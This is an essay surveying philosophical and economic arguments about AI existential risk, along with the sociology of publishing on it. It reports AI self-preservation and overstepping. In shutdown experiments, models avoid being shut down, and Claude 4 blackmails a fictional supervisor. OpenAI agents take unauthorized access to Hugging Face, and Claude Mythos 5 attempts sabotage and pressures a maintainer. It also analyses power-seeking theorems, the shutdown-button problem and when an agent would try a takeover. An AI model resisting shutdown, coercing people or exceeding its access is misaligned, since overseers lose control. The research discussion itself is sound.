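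If an accident could win support for a ban, preventing that accident could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

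Cappelen and colleagues object that oversight has to work for thousands of years. To have a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, humanity must keep the average yearly risk below about one in 28,000. Human overseers make mistakes and shutdown switches can fail, and Cappelen and colleagues expect each new AI ability to outpace existing safety tools for a while. But small yearly risks add up to near-certain disaster only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%.

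"Alignment" is easy to satisfy in this scheme. An AI that ignored its makers' wishes and spent its time on obscure mathematics would count as aligned, because it would have no reason to destroy anyone. A reader who assumes the usual, stricter meaning will give this story too low a probability and so overestimate the chance of doom.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI systems could remain harmlessly indifferent to people. They argue that if an AI left Earth, the labs would try to build another that they could exploit. Powerful systems would also compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. Rory Svarc defends the alignment story against this objection, arguing in part that such pressures may not push AI as far as destroying humanity. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

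The arithmetic works like Carlsmith's, since in both calculations humanity survives if any one barrier holds. Reversing the burden of proof mainly affects critics who only find gaps in the argument. Müller and Cannon's objection, for example, is not a survival story, so someone who relies on it still has to say which of the four survival stories to expect.

### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

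Some philosophers accept that AI might take power but question whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that it would be. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 95%, while the median superforecaster gave it 40%. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should always keep power, but worries about systems that have escaped human control taking it from them.

Cappelen and colleagues use a different definition, counting extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. On their definition, humanity would still have survived if AI systems governed the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Two people using different definitions could therefore expect the same future and report different chances of doom.

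The philosopher Adam Bales has examined an earlier step in the argument, from AI systems gaining power to people losing it. The second doesn't necessarily follow from the first. An AI that ran the electricity grid would have a lot of power, but the people it served might have more control over their lives than before if they could still replace it. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the AI's power comes at people's expense and that they can't take it back.

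The meaning of "extinction" is also unclear. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli points out that writers on extinction rarely say who "we" are. Several of them accept that humanity could survive the end of *Homo sapiens*. If our distant descendants evolved into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and enjoyed our books, few people would call that our extinction. But a definition of "we" broad enough to include those descendants might also include some AI systems.

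Whether an AI could be one of us depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so no AI could be one of us. Supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self. They often appeal to brain transplants, because many people think they would go wherever their brain and memories went. On this approach, an AI with the right kind of mental life might be one of us, and humanity might survive in a future containing only such AIs.

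The choice can also make AI look more dangerous. Suppose everyone copied their mind into a computer and discarded their body. On the psychological approach, humanity might have survived, but an animalist would say everyone had died.

Sauchelli's argument weakens the inference from "AI replaces *Homo sapiens*" to "humanity is extinct", but it doesn't affect the chance that AI will kill the people who are alive now. If an AI killed everyone and then created eight billion new humans, humanity would exist on any definition, but the people it killed would still be dead. The argument matters most to people who care about the long-term future and would count some artificial minds as part of it.

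### A slower route

The standard premises describe an AI that gains power and uses it against people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive route and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which AI causes many smaller harms that make one another worse. Manipulation erodes trust in institutions, insecure systems invite attacks, and economic disruption weakens governments that might otherwise respond. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

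The accumulative route doesn't require any AI to seek power or even be misaligned, so objections to instrumental convergence don't apply to it. Carlsmith's fourth premise is false in this scenario because no system causes great damage by seeking power, so the accumulative route adds to the risk that Carlsmith estimated. If someone gave the power-seeking route a 5% chance, and the accumulative route a 3% chance if the first doesn't happen, their total would be just under 8%.

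The four survival stories offer less protection against this route. Overseers who look for systems that plan to destroy humanity would find none, and the systems that cause the harm need not be extremely powerful. But societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and economic collapses. To show that this route leads to an existential catastrophe, Kasirzadeh needs a reason to think AI would damage the capacity to recover faster than people could rebuild it.

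## Attempts to prove that AI agents will seek power

Most versions of the argument for catastrophe depend on the claim that AI systems would seek power given almost any goal. Omohundro's chess program and Bostrom's paperclip maker illustrate the claim, but two examples can't show that it holds for most goals, and "most" is unclear without a way to count goals. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove the claim mathematically, and philosophers have examined how much of it the theorems cover.

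### Two rooms and an off state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to another state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

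In their main example, an agent stands in a hallway with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The other two lead to rooms, one on the left and one on the right, and once the agent enters a room, it can't return to the hallway. Each room has two spots. The agent can stay in either spot in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one and has to come straight back if it visits the other.

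Suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into one that makes going right the best choice, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the spots on the right. For example, if being off is worth 3, each spot on the left 2 and each spot on the right 1, the swap makes one spot on the right worth 3 and being off worth 1. So across all the ways of relabelling the rewards, going right is best at least as often as shutting down. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, going right is best 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%.

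Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could expect from there on, over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-d}{d}\;E\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward from the best plan that starts in state $s$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect. A reward one step later counts $d$ times as much, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two. The left-hand room has a power of 7/12 for a very patient agent.

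The general theorem is that if the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power under most relabellings. It follows that the best plan for a very patient agent usually avoids ending up in any one particular state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost's touch ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. The tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows. An agent that can either shut down or settle permanently in any of 1,000 other states would prefer shutdown under only about one relabelling in 1,001.

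Seeking power isn't always best, even in this setting. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is best for two-thirds of random reward functions. They point out that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that developers try to choose good rewards rather than drawing them at random. They only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

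### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual discussion conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which Carlsmith's argument needs, is that many agents would pursue power to such an extent that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

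Money would help Thorstad achieve most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Many people pursue money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An AI with several goals might likewise find power useful and still refuse to kill people to get it. Even the weakest claim depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin (2025) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that neither leading account of promotion supports the dangerous conclusions.

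Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous. Resistance to shutdown matters as a reply to people who say we could always switch off a dangerous AI, but that reply assumes the AI is already doing something dangerous. An agent might avoid shutdown so that it can go on saving whales. Power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and for some goals that ability would be good for humanity.

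In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Nothing the agent does there, such as counting sheep, affects anyone. By Turner's own theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If Dreamland has ten states and the rewards are random, entering it is best 76% of the time, compared with 24% for the single off state.

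This leaves a defender of the theorem with two unattractive answers. If most agents would go to Dreamland, developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are hardly different from being off, then counting the states in the diagram is a poor way to predict what the agent will do, both here and in the original example. Scott Alexander's 50% rule for total ignorance had the same fault, since its answer depended on how one divided up the possibilities. A real AI might still resist shutdown, because its goals might concern the outside world, and neither shutdown nor Dreamland would help it achieve them. But that is a claim about the goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed not to need one.

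The third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do under relabelled rewards may be irrelevant. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, this person would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most relabellings favour a crime, but this doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. The person's upbringing and moral judgement made the original values much more likely than the swapped ones.

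That point is right about the theorem, which doesn't cover how an agent gets its goals. But the point doesn't show that training an AI works as reliably as bringing up a child.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to supply the missing account in 2023, with a model that Thorstad (2026) reviews in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the model, training guarantees that the agent behaves perfectly in every state it has visited, but does not limit the rewards the agent attaches to unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely. When the agent reaches a new state from which it can shut down or move to many other new states, the swapping argument applies again, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

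Thorstad objects that systems don't learn this way. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is not equally likely to steal or leave an unattended albino snake. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned to similar cases, so the assumption of equal likelihood is false for them. It is still unknown how well they do this in very different situations, and developers can't train an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world.

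### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim without Markov processes or reward functions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns her desires at random. He assumes that no possible world is expected to suit her better than any other, that she is as likely to value a world above the average as below it, and that learning how much she likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another.

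If Sia has just two options, she is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. Gallow takes this as evidence against convergence. But even odds aren't very reassuring if one option is to kill everyone and use their atoms for something else. With $n$ options, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one, which is 12.5% when there are four.

Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a single known outcome, while each of two others could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. If her desires follow a bell curve, she picks the predictable action 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. An average over four outcomes is usually close to the middle, while a single outcome can be very good or very bad, so the predictable action is more often the best of the three and also more often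 the worst.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom expected. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is towards early choices that leave more choices for later, and it helps to reconcile Gallow's even odds with Turner's theorem. Suppose one first move leads to nine possible plans and another leads to only one. Each plan in a pair may be equally likely to be the better one. But if all ten plans are equally likely to be the best overall, then 90% of the time Sia should make the move that leads to nine of them.

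Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power. Eliminating humanity could reduce Sia's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The biases he describes can also conflict, since an action that leaves many choices open usually makes the future harder to predict. When a reader raised such a case in an online discussion of the draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow answered that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

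The assumption that Sia's desires are unrelated is the weakest part of the model. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably also value a world with a million and one. Extra steel and electricity help to satisfy desires with this kind of pattern much more often than they help to satisfy random preferences over whole worlds. Gallow found no bias towards resources partly because he gave Sia desires that hardly any real agent would have.

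*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by making no assumption about how desires are distributed. It treats the possibility that people will overrule an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. But it concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. An AI with a reason to escape human control may still have a much stronger reason not to try.

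### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney, whose review of Carlsmith's report put the risk at 3.5%, thinks the sceptics have gone too far. He had read an early version of Thorstad's critique, circulated as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces the reward functions of reinforcement learning with ordinary decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to an outcome.

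Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if the agent could bring about all the same lotteries from it, plus others. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

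Survival usually counts as power in this sense. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also adds power, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power are less clear examples, because they don't help with every aim.

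Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but they imply that agents will sometimes take risks to gain power, which isn't obvious from the definition.

The larger difficulty is that few real choices fit the definition, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%.

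An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it is sure to avoid the disaster, to the second, where the chance of disaster is about 8%. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. We can't say which position an agent will treat as more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

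This problem disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, because it could then bring about any outcome with certainty and so achieve any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be most predictive when an AI has a good chance of taking over completely, and to have little predictive value when many powerful agents constrain one another.

Even then, an agent might choose not to try to seize power. If complete success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, an agent whose ordinary prospects are worth 0.2 should try if its chance of success is above 20%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.9 should wait until its chance is above 90%. This supports MacAskill's suggestion that an AI with odd aims might prefer a safe share of the world's resources, but the protection weakens as AI systems become more capable and their chance of success rises.

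One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. The example doesn't cover agents that want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves it to others to work out when such agents would try to disempower people. He also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

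### Whether an agent would leave the button alone

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks what it would take to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. Unlike Turner's theorem, they don't depend on counting reward functions.

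Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 10 to it if nobody presses its shutdown button and 4 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 50%, the agent's expected value from leaving the button alone is 7. Lowering that chance to 10% would raise the expected value to 9.4, so the agent should do so if it can, and should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 for the opportunity. If it valued shutdown more than carrying on, it would try to get someone to press the button. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between shutdown and carrying on.

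Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and cares about interfering with the button only for its effects. He also proves that agents will often interfere even when they have to give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog generally prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but once told to drop them, it prefers to drop them. An AI that cares about human wishes could change its preferences in the same way, and so would not be indifferent to interfering with the button after someone has asked it to stop.

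A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 to an AI, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and shutting down is worth 0. If the AI puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40 and the AI should want to stop.

But this works only if the AI minds the catastrophe. If it values the catastrophe at 0, carrying on is still worth 9.5 after the request, and it has mainly learned that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad is aware of this, but argues that anyone who expects such indifference needs to give a reason for it. He doesn't think imperfect alignment is enough, since his dog doesn't always obey him but, he writes, "will not eat me". Thornley's theorem therefore shows what a badly misaligned agent would do about an off switch,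 but it can't show how likely developers are to build such an agent.

Thornley and colleagues have also tried to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much performance. In one simple game, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects every coin. An agent with Thornley's training chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one would bring. That loss could be worth accepting for an AI that might otherwise resist shutdown with disastrous results, so the method's value depends on a risk that Thorstad disputes.

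### What agents have done

Experiments can test the weaker claims directly. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

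A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed their resistance to shutdown. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and had no strong desire to survive. That is consistent with instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a desire. Omohundro's chess program avoids being switched off only because it can't win at chess once it is off. The experiment supports the claim that agents sometimes pursue survival as a means, but it also shows that clear instructions can usually override this.

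Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could read a set of invented emails. The emails implied that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

That supervisor was fictional, but in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

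The agents took access that nobody had given them, which is some evidence for Thorstad's middle claim, that agents will pursue power as well as benefit from it. It is not evidence for his strongest claim, because breaking into one company's systems is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

In the same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to sabotage a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. This too is evidence about the middle claim, not the strongest one.

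Thorstad's optimism rests partly on how well models answer moral questions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concluded that such systems are unlikely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. But a model might recognise that an act is wrong when asked about it and still do it during a task.

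Neither of the July incidents involved an AI resisting shutdown, and both took place in cybersecurity tests, where the task often includes breaking into systems. The institute had also turned off the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. None of these agents had a realistic chance of gaining the near-absolute power that Tarsney thinks would tempt almost any agent, so their failure to seek it is only weak evidence that a more capable system wouldn't.

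## Journals, workshops and fellowships as places of exchange

The models, premises and theorems described so far reached economists and philosophers through journals, workshops and paid fellowships. There, people who had worried about AI for years dealt with editors, referees and colleagues who judge arguments by different standards. The historian of physics Peter Galison calls a setting where such groups cooperate through a limited shared language a trading zone.

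### Trading without agreeing

Galison developed the idea in his book *Image and Logic* (1997) to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics work together. These groups have separate journals and conferences, and they often disagree about what exists and what would prove it. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that groups so far apart can't fully translate one another's claims. In *Trading Zone*, a chapter that builds on the book, Galison borrows an explanation from anthropology. Two peoples can agree on rules of exchange even if the goods mean entirely different things to each.

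In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) gives the example of two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be sacred to one and an ornament to the other. They need to agree only on the exchange.

People who trade regularly tend to develop a language for trading. It may start as a few shared words and grow into a pidgin, a simplified language for a limited range of business. Some pidgins become creoles, which are rich enough for children to grow up speaking. Galison thinks biochemistry developed out of biology and chemistry in this way. But many such languages die. "Neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, more or less disappeared.

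Trade also changes how specialists write. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The volume for experimenters gave rules for calculating how likely a collision is to produce a certain result by drawing diagrams and turning them into a formula. The volume for theorists explained why the rules work and where they fail. Jones's cutoff for acceptable risk resembles the experimenters' rules. Anyone can calculate the largest risk worth taking from a growth rate, a risk aversion and a value of life, without an opinion about why an AI might kill people.

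The smallest trading zone that Galison describes formed around a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists both calculated how many curves of a certain kind fit on a certain surface. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425, while the physicists got 317,206,375 by methods that the mathematicians found incomprehensible. The mathematicians then discovered an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. This gave each group a reason to learn how the other worked, and joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

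In 2007 Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman sorted trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely and whether their cultures merge.

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is free | Inter-language: the groups build a new common field | Fractionated: the groups share objects, or rely on people who speak both languages |
| Cooperation is forced | Subversive: one group's culture replaces the other's | Enforced: one group makes the other work for it without sharing its culture |

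Biochemistry belongs in the top left cell, but Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) stress in *Trading zones revisited* that this is just one of many ways separate communities communicate. A collaboration can also move between cells over time.

Groups that stay separate often depend on someone with interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he couldn't have run an experiment or done the mathematics. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development*, describe a later test in which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same written questions. Expert judges picked Collins as the physicist slightly more often.

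That level of fluency is rare. Gorman spent parts of two years working with a materials scientist and thought his own expertise was well below Collins's. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2016) warn against diluting the idea into an "interactional expertise lite" that would apply very widely.

Groups can also cooperate by sharing a boundary object. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, define this as something flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where amateur collectors, university administrators and professional biologists all cared about the state's birds and mammals for different reasons. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, gave collectors precise rules for preparing and describing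 each animal. He could then use their specimens as evidence for his theories of evolution, whether or not the collectors cared about the theories.

### Seven desk rejections

Jakub Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has written about how hard it was to publish *The Economics of p(doom)*, his paper with Klaus Prettner on how much extinction risk a planner would accept. Conference and seminar audiences received it well, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about possible futures, which replied that the topic was outside its scope.

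Another journal did send the paper to two referees and then rejected it. One referee complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support, and the other raised a similar objection. The first referee also found the definitions of alignment and "correctability" too abstract, with no practical way of achieving either. One of the two also thought the assumption that people could never reverse an AI takeover was too absolute.

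The paper's word was "corrigibility", a standard term in alignment research. A referee with interactional expertise in that field would probably have known it.

Growiec replied that the probabilities have to be subjective because there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI and dying out. He added that the central argument doesn't depend on any particular probability. This is true of most of the paper, which calculates how much risk would be acceptable without needing to estimate the actual risk. The referees' complaint is stronger against the conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety, which depends on how large the danger is and how much spending would reduce it.

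The objection about irreversibility also seems fair. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be permanent because AI would improve so much faster than people. That advantage makes permanence likely, but not certain, if the AI is hostile and united.

None of the objections Growiec reports is about how the paper values life, the assumption that most affects its numbers. Using Jones's value of life instead would raise one of the paper's main cutoffs more than fiftyfold. A growth economist could have found that problem without knowing anything about AI.

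Growiec now lists the paper as a 2026 open-access article in *Economic Modelling*. In a draft from April 2026, he and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and an editor for their suggestions. The process took little more than a year from the first working paper in March 2025, which is quick for economics. In May 2026 Growiec and Prettner posted the files needed to reproduce their results.

Growiec and Prettner's language became slightly milder. In April 2025 they called current safety efforts "vastly insufficient", and a year later they called them "insufficient". They had been blunter on LessWrong, where they wrote that the world spends "close to zero dollars" on an imminent existential risk. But the published argument still assumes an irreversible takeover and uses illustrative probabilities, which suggests that not every economist would share the first referees' objections.

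### What one author's experience can show

This is one author's account of one paper, and Growiec admits that he was frustrated when he wrote the account. Journals also reject many papers on ordinary subjects without review. If seven journals decide independently and each desk-rejects half of its submissions, an average paper has less than a 1% chance of being desk-rejected by all seven. If each desk-rejects 80%, the chance is 21%. The rejections might therefore reflect hostility to the subject or an ambitious choice of journals.

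Growiec's other work on the danger has had mixed success with journals. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) appeared in a journal of economic development, but *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) is still a working paper. A researcher who replied to Growiec's complaint reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections. The same researcher had found it even harder to publish on how to survive a nuclear winter, so journals may be reluctant to publish work on global catastrophes in general.

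Growiec suspects that editors avoid the subject partly because people dislike thinking about their own deaths, though he offers no direct evidence. He also wrote in an online discussion that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to play it safe. Small changes to established models are much easier to publish, but he thinks the results are often irrelevant or misleading. He also finds that most of his colleagues assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

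Jones's experience fits this explanation. His model of growth and extinction appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal, and the NBER included his work on safety spending in an invited volume. Both papers use a planner, a utility function and a value of life, which any economist can check, and represent the danger from AI as a single number. Growiec and Prettner used much more of the forums' vocabulary, including orthogonality, corrigibility and takeover. But Jones was a famous growth theorist before he wrote about extinction, and with only two cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the form of the work and how much from his reputation.

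### Whether AI 2027 needed a referee

A similar dispute arose over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published it in April 2025, along with long supplements on the forecasts behind it. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, examined the timeline models and judged them bad. Cowen, who had been asking for refereed work since 2023, called the critique excellent and said the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal.

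This conclusion baffled a defender of the forecast. The critique was public, so titotal might seem to have already done a referee's job.

Another participant replied that referees find mistakes before publication, when an editor can still insist on changes. Far fewer people would read titotal's critique than had read *AI 2027*. Most readers couldn't check the models, and would take the pages of supplementary analysis as a sign that the forecasters were competent. The forecasters had also accepted only some of titotal's points, and there was no editor to make them answer the rest. The participant compared this with machine learning, where many widely shared papers that skip peer review fail to replicate.

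The online extension of Jones's model had a coding error that made pauses look less worthwhile. A good referee might have caught it earlier, which supports this case for review, though referees often don't check code.

On the other hand, a journal might have refused to send *AI 2027* to referees, as seven journals did with Growiec and Prettner's paper. Even if it had gone through as quickly as that paper eventually did, it would have come out in mid-2026, when much of the period it covered was over.

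Open Philanthropy had tried something in between when it published reviews of Carlsmith's report, so readers could see the disagreements next to the original. But Open Philanthropy both employed Carlsmith and chose the reviewers, and no independent editor could hold the report back until he had answered them. Growiec prefers anonymous peer review for a similar reason. When reviewers are publicly known, the writers have often picked them.

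### Where philosophers met the argument

Many of the philosophers in this debate spent time at the same few institutions. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford employed philosophers and economists to study how to do the most good with limited resources. Thorstad, Tarsney, Thornley and Trammell worked there.

The Global Priorities Institute wrote its research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* when AI was a new subject for the institute. The agenda covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship, along with the possible benefits of AI and the moral status of digital minds. The institute wrote that it was just as interested in careful work arguing against these risks as in work arguing for them, and it listed Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis and Chalmers's defence of it as examples of relevant research. It added that readers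 didn't have to be longtermists to care about the subject, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation that works to reduce risks from AI, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. One of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, had previously worked on subjects such as language, religion and the philosophy of mind. He told Rutgers University, his employer, that the fellowship had made him increasingly interested in the risks AI poses to people. He later designed a course on the philosophy of AI and co-wrote a survey of the arguments for catastrophe, in a journal that publishes introductions for specialists and non-specialists.

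The fellowship didn't make him a single-minded advocate. In the same interview he said that the difficulties behind the power-seeking argument are not inevitable, and that people should worry just as much about AI-driven misinformation. He also edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The issue let philosophers publish on AI safety in an established journal, with a guest editor who already knew the subject and its vocabulary.

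Sceptics and worried philosophers also spoke at the same events. The MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, at the Australian National University, had three talks on its programme. Seth Lazar, who runs the lab, argued that the risks of existing systems and of gradual improvements to them should take priority, because people can't reduce a technology's risks efficiently until they understand it. Kirk-Giannini reassessed the power-seeking argument in light of recent objections and concluded that there is still cause for serious concern. Thorstad argued against the singularity hypothesis.

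All three speakers were philosophers, so they already agreed on what counts as an argument and could go straight to disagreeing about AI. This may be one reason philosophers took up the subject more easily than economists did. Bostrom's case was already a chain of claims in prose, so a philosopher could number the claims and look for a false one, while an economist had to build a model before other economists had anything to check.

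### Who learned whose language

Some anthropological linguists have argued that when one group dominates another, the weaker group often supplies the grammar of their shared language and the stronger group supplies the words. Galison suspects something similar happened in radar work during the Second World War. Theoretical physicists had much higher standing than radio engineers. The physicists supplied the shared terms, while the engineers supplied the methods of calculation. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to describe a device by its inputs and outputs and ignore what happened inside it. He later used the same approach in his Nobel-winning work on quantum electrodynamics.

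Most of the vocabulary in the debate about AI, including "alignment", "takeover" and "p(doom)", came from the forums and from Bostrom. Economics and philosophy supplied the forms of argument, which are the equivalent of grammar here, such as planners, cutoffs, numbered premises and theorems. If the linguists' pattern held, in which the stronger party supplies the words, the AI-risk community would be the stronger party. It plainly isn't stronger in academic prestige, though it may be in money.

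Some economists and philosophers have become fluent in the community's language. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, his slides for an AI safety seminar, Growiec (2026) says he used to study economic growth on the principle of "the more, the better". He now calls himself a doomer, supports a pause in the race to build more capable AI, and writes short stories in which AI destroys humanity. Collins, by contrast, learned to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist without having to take sides in physics.

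It is hard to tell whether learning the forums' language persuades people or whether people who are already worried are more likely to learn it. People can know it well and still disagree. Thorstad has read the forums' arguments closely, yet he put the risk in Carlsmith's argument at 0.00002%.

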